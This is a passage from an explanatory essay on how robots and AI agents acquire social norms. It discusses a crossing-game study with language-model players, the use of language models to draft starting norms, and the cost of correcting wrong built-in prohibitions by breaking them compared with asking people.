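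Their most detailed results come from a different test, in which small networks copied a language model's decisions and played against 24 new participants. With the three principles in the language model's prompt, the two players' combined score was nearly four times as high as without them, and 43% higher than when two people played each other. But a prompt that simply put avoiding collisions ahead of crossing first achieved most of the improvement over the unguided model, and the score with the three principles was only 12% higher.

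It is also doubtful whether all three principles are norms in the sense used here. They describe what led to high scores, and the researchers didn't ask the players what they would demand of each other. The third principle partly reflects the scoring. The vehicle loses less in a collision, so the researchers encouraged agents driving it to be more assertive. A designer who built this principle into a car would be starting it off with a rule shaped partly by a computer game's scoring. On a real street, many people would demand that the driver give way precisely because the pedestrian has more to lose.

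### Language models as a source of starting norms

In 2019, someone had to collect and write down the starting norms. Language models have since learned a lot about human customs from text, so they might now supply many of those norms.

Results from the crossing game give some reason for caution. Yang and colleagues had five language models take over from human players at thousands of points in recorded rounds of the game, with only a neutral description of the task. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-4-Maverick increased the estimated risk of a collision without becoming more likely to cross first. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite became more likely to cross first, but at a higher risk of collision. GPT-5.4-Mini was safer than the human players but gave way too often. All five coordinated better when the prompt included the three principles.

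These were small, fast models that had to choose a speed every half second. A model may identify that one side should yield and still choose a poor speed. The longer prompt also contained practical advice, such as accelerating decisively with a clear head start, so it conveyed some skill along with the norms.

But the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar weakness in NormGym, where it was far better at following a rule it was given than at discovering one. The choice of model matters too, since o3 and Grok 4 behaved in the Infocom games as if they had quite different starting norms.

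Language models can still make the hybrid much easier to build. A designer no longer has to write norms like "don't take other people's things" by hand, and a model can draft a long list of plausible norms for a nursing home in minutes. But the list will describe nursing homes in general, so residents and staff have to remove the norms that don't apply to their home and add the ones no outsider could know.

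### When the starting norms are wrong

Some errors will remain after that check. The researchers may have asked the wrong people, the household may have relaxed a rule since then, or the owner may have moved the robot to another town. The hybrid is supposed to correct such errors through learning, but none of the three systems tests this. Robby's norms never changed, and Yang and colleagues derived their principles once from recorded games. A person can switch some of the taxi's norms on or off, but the taxi can't follow a new norm without retraining.

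Learning is also least effective where a starting norm forbids too much. If designers block an action, the robot never performs it, so it never finds out that nobody would have minded. As with the imaginary rules in NormGym, obeying the norm draws no complaints, so the norm appears to work.

The robot could test its starting norms by breaking them, but this would undo much of the benefit. Suppose that 18 of the 360 built-in prohibitions are wrong, and that people reprimand one violation in four when a norm is real. As calculated earlier, the robot needs 11 violations without a reprimand to be fairly sure that a norm doesn't exist. If the norm does exist, it can stop at the first reprimand, which takes about 3.8 violations on average. Testing all 360 would therefore take about

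$$342 \times 3.8 + 18 \times 11 \approx 1{,}500$$

violations, three times as many as the 480 it needs to learn the missing norms. For about 4% of the real norms, nobody would object in 11 tries, so the robot would also wrongly discard about 14 of them.

The robot could learn norms far more easily by asking. At ten seconds per question, a member of staff could go through all 360 prohibitions in an hour, and repeat this every year in case the norms change. People make mistakes about their own norms, especially prohibitions, so it would help to ask several people. The robot could also watch which actions draw no objection when others do them, although current models learn little from this.

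The robot could also prevent some of the remaining 480 violations by asking before it does anything its norms don't cover. But it would then interrupt people constantly in its first weeks, and on a busy ward the interruptions would soon become violations too.
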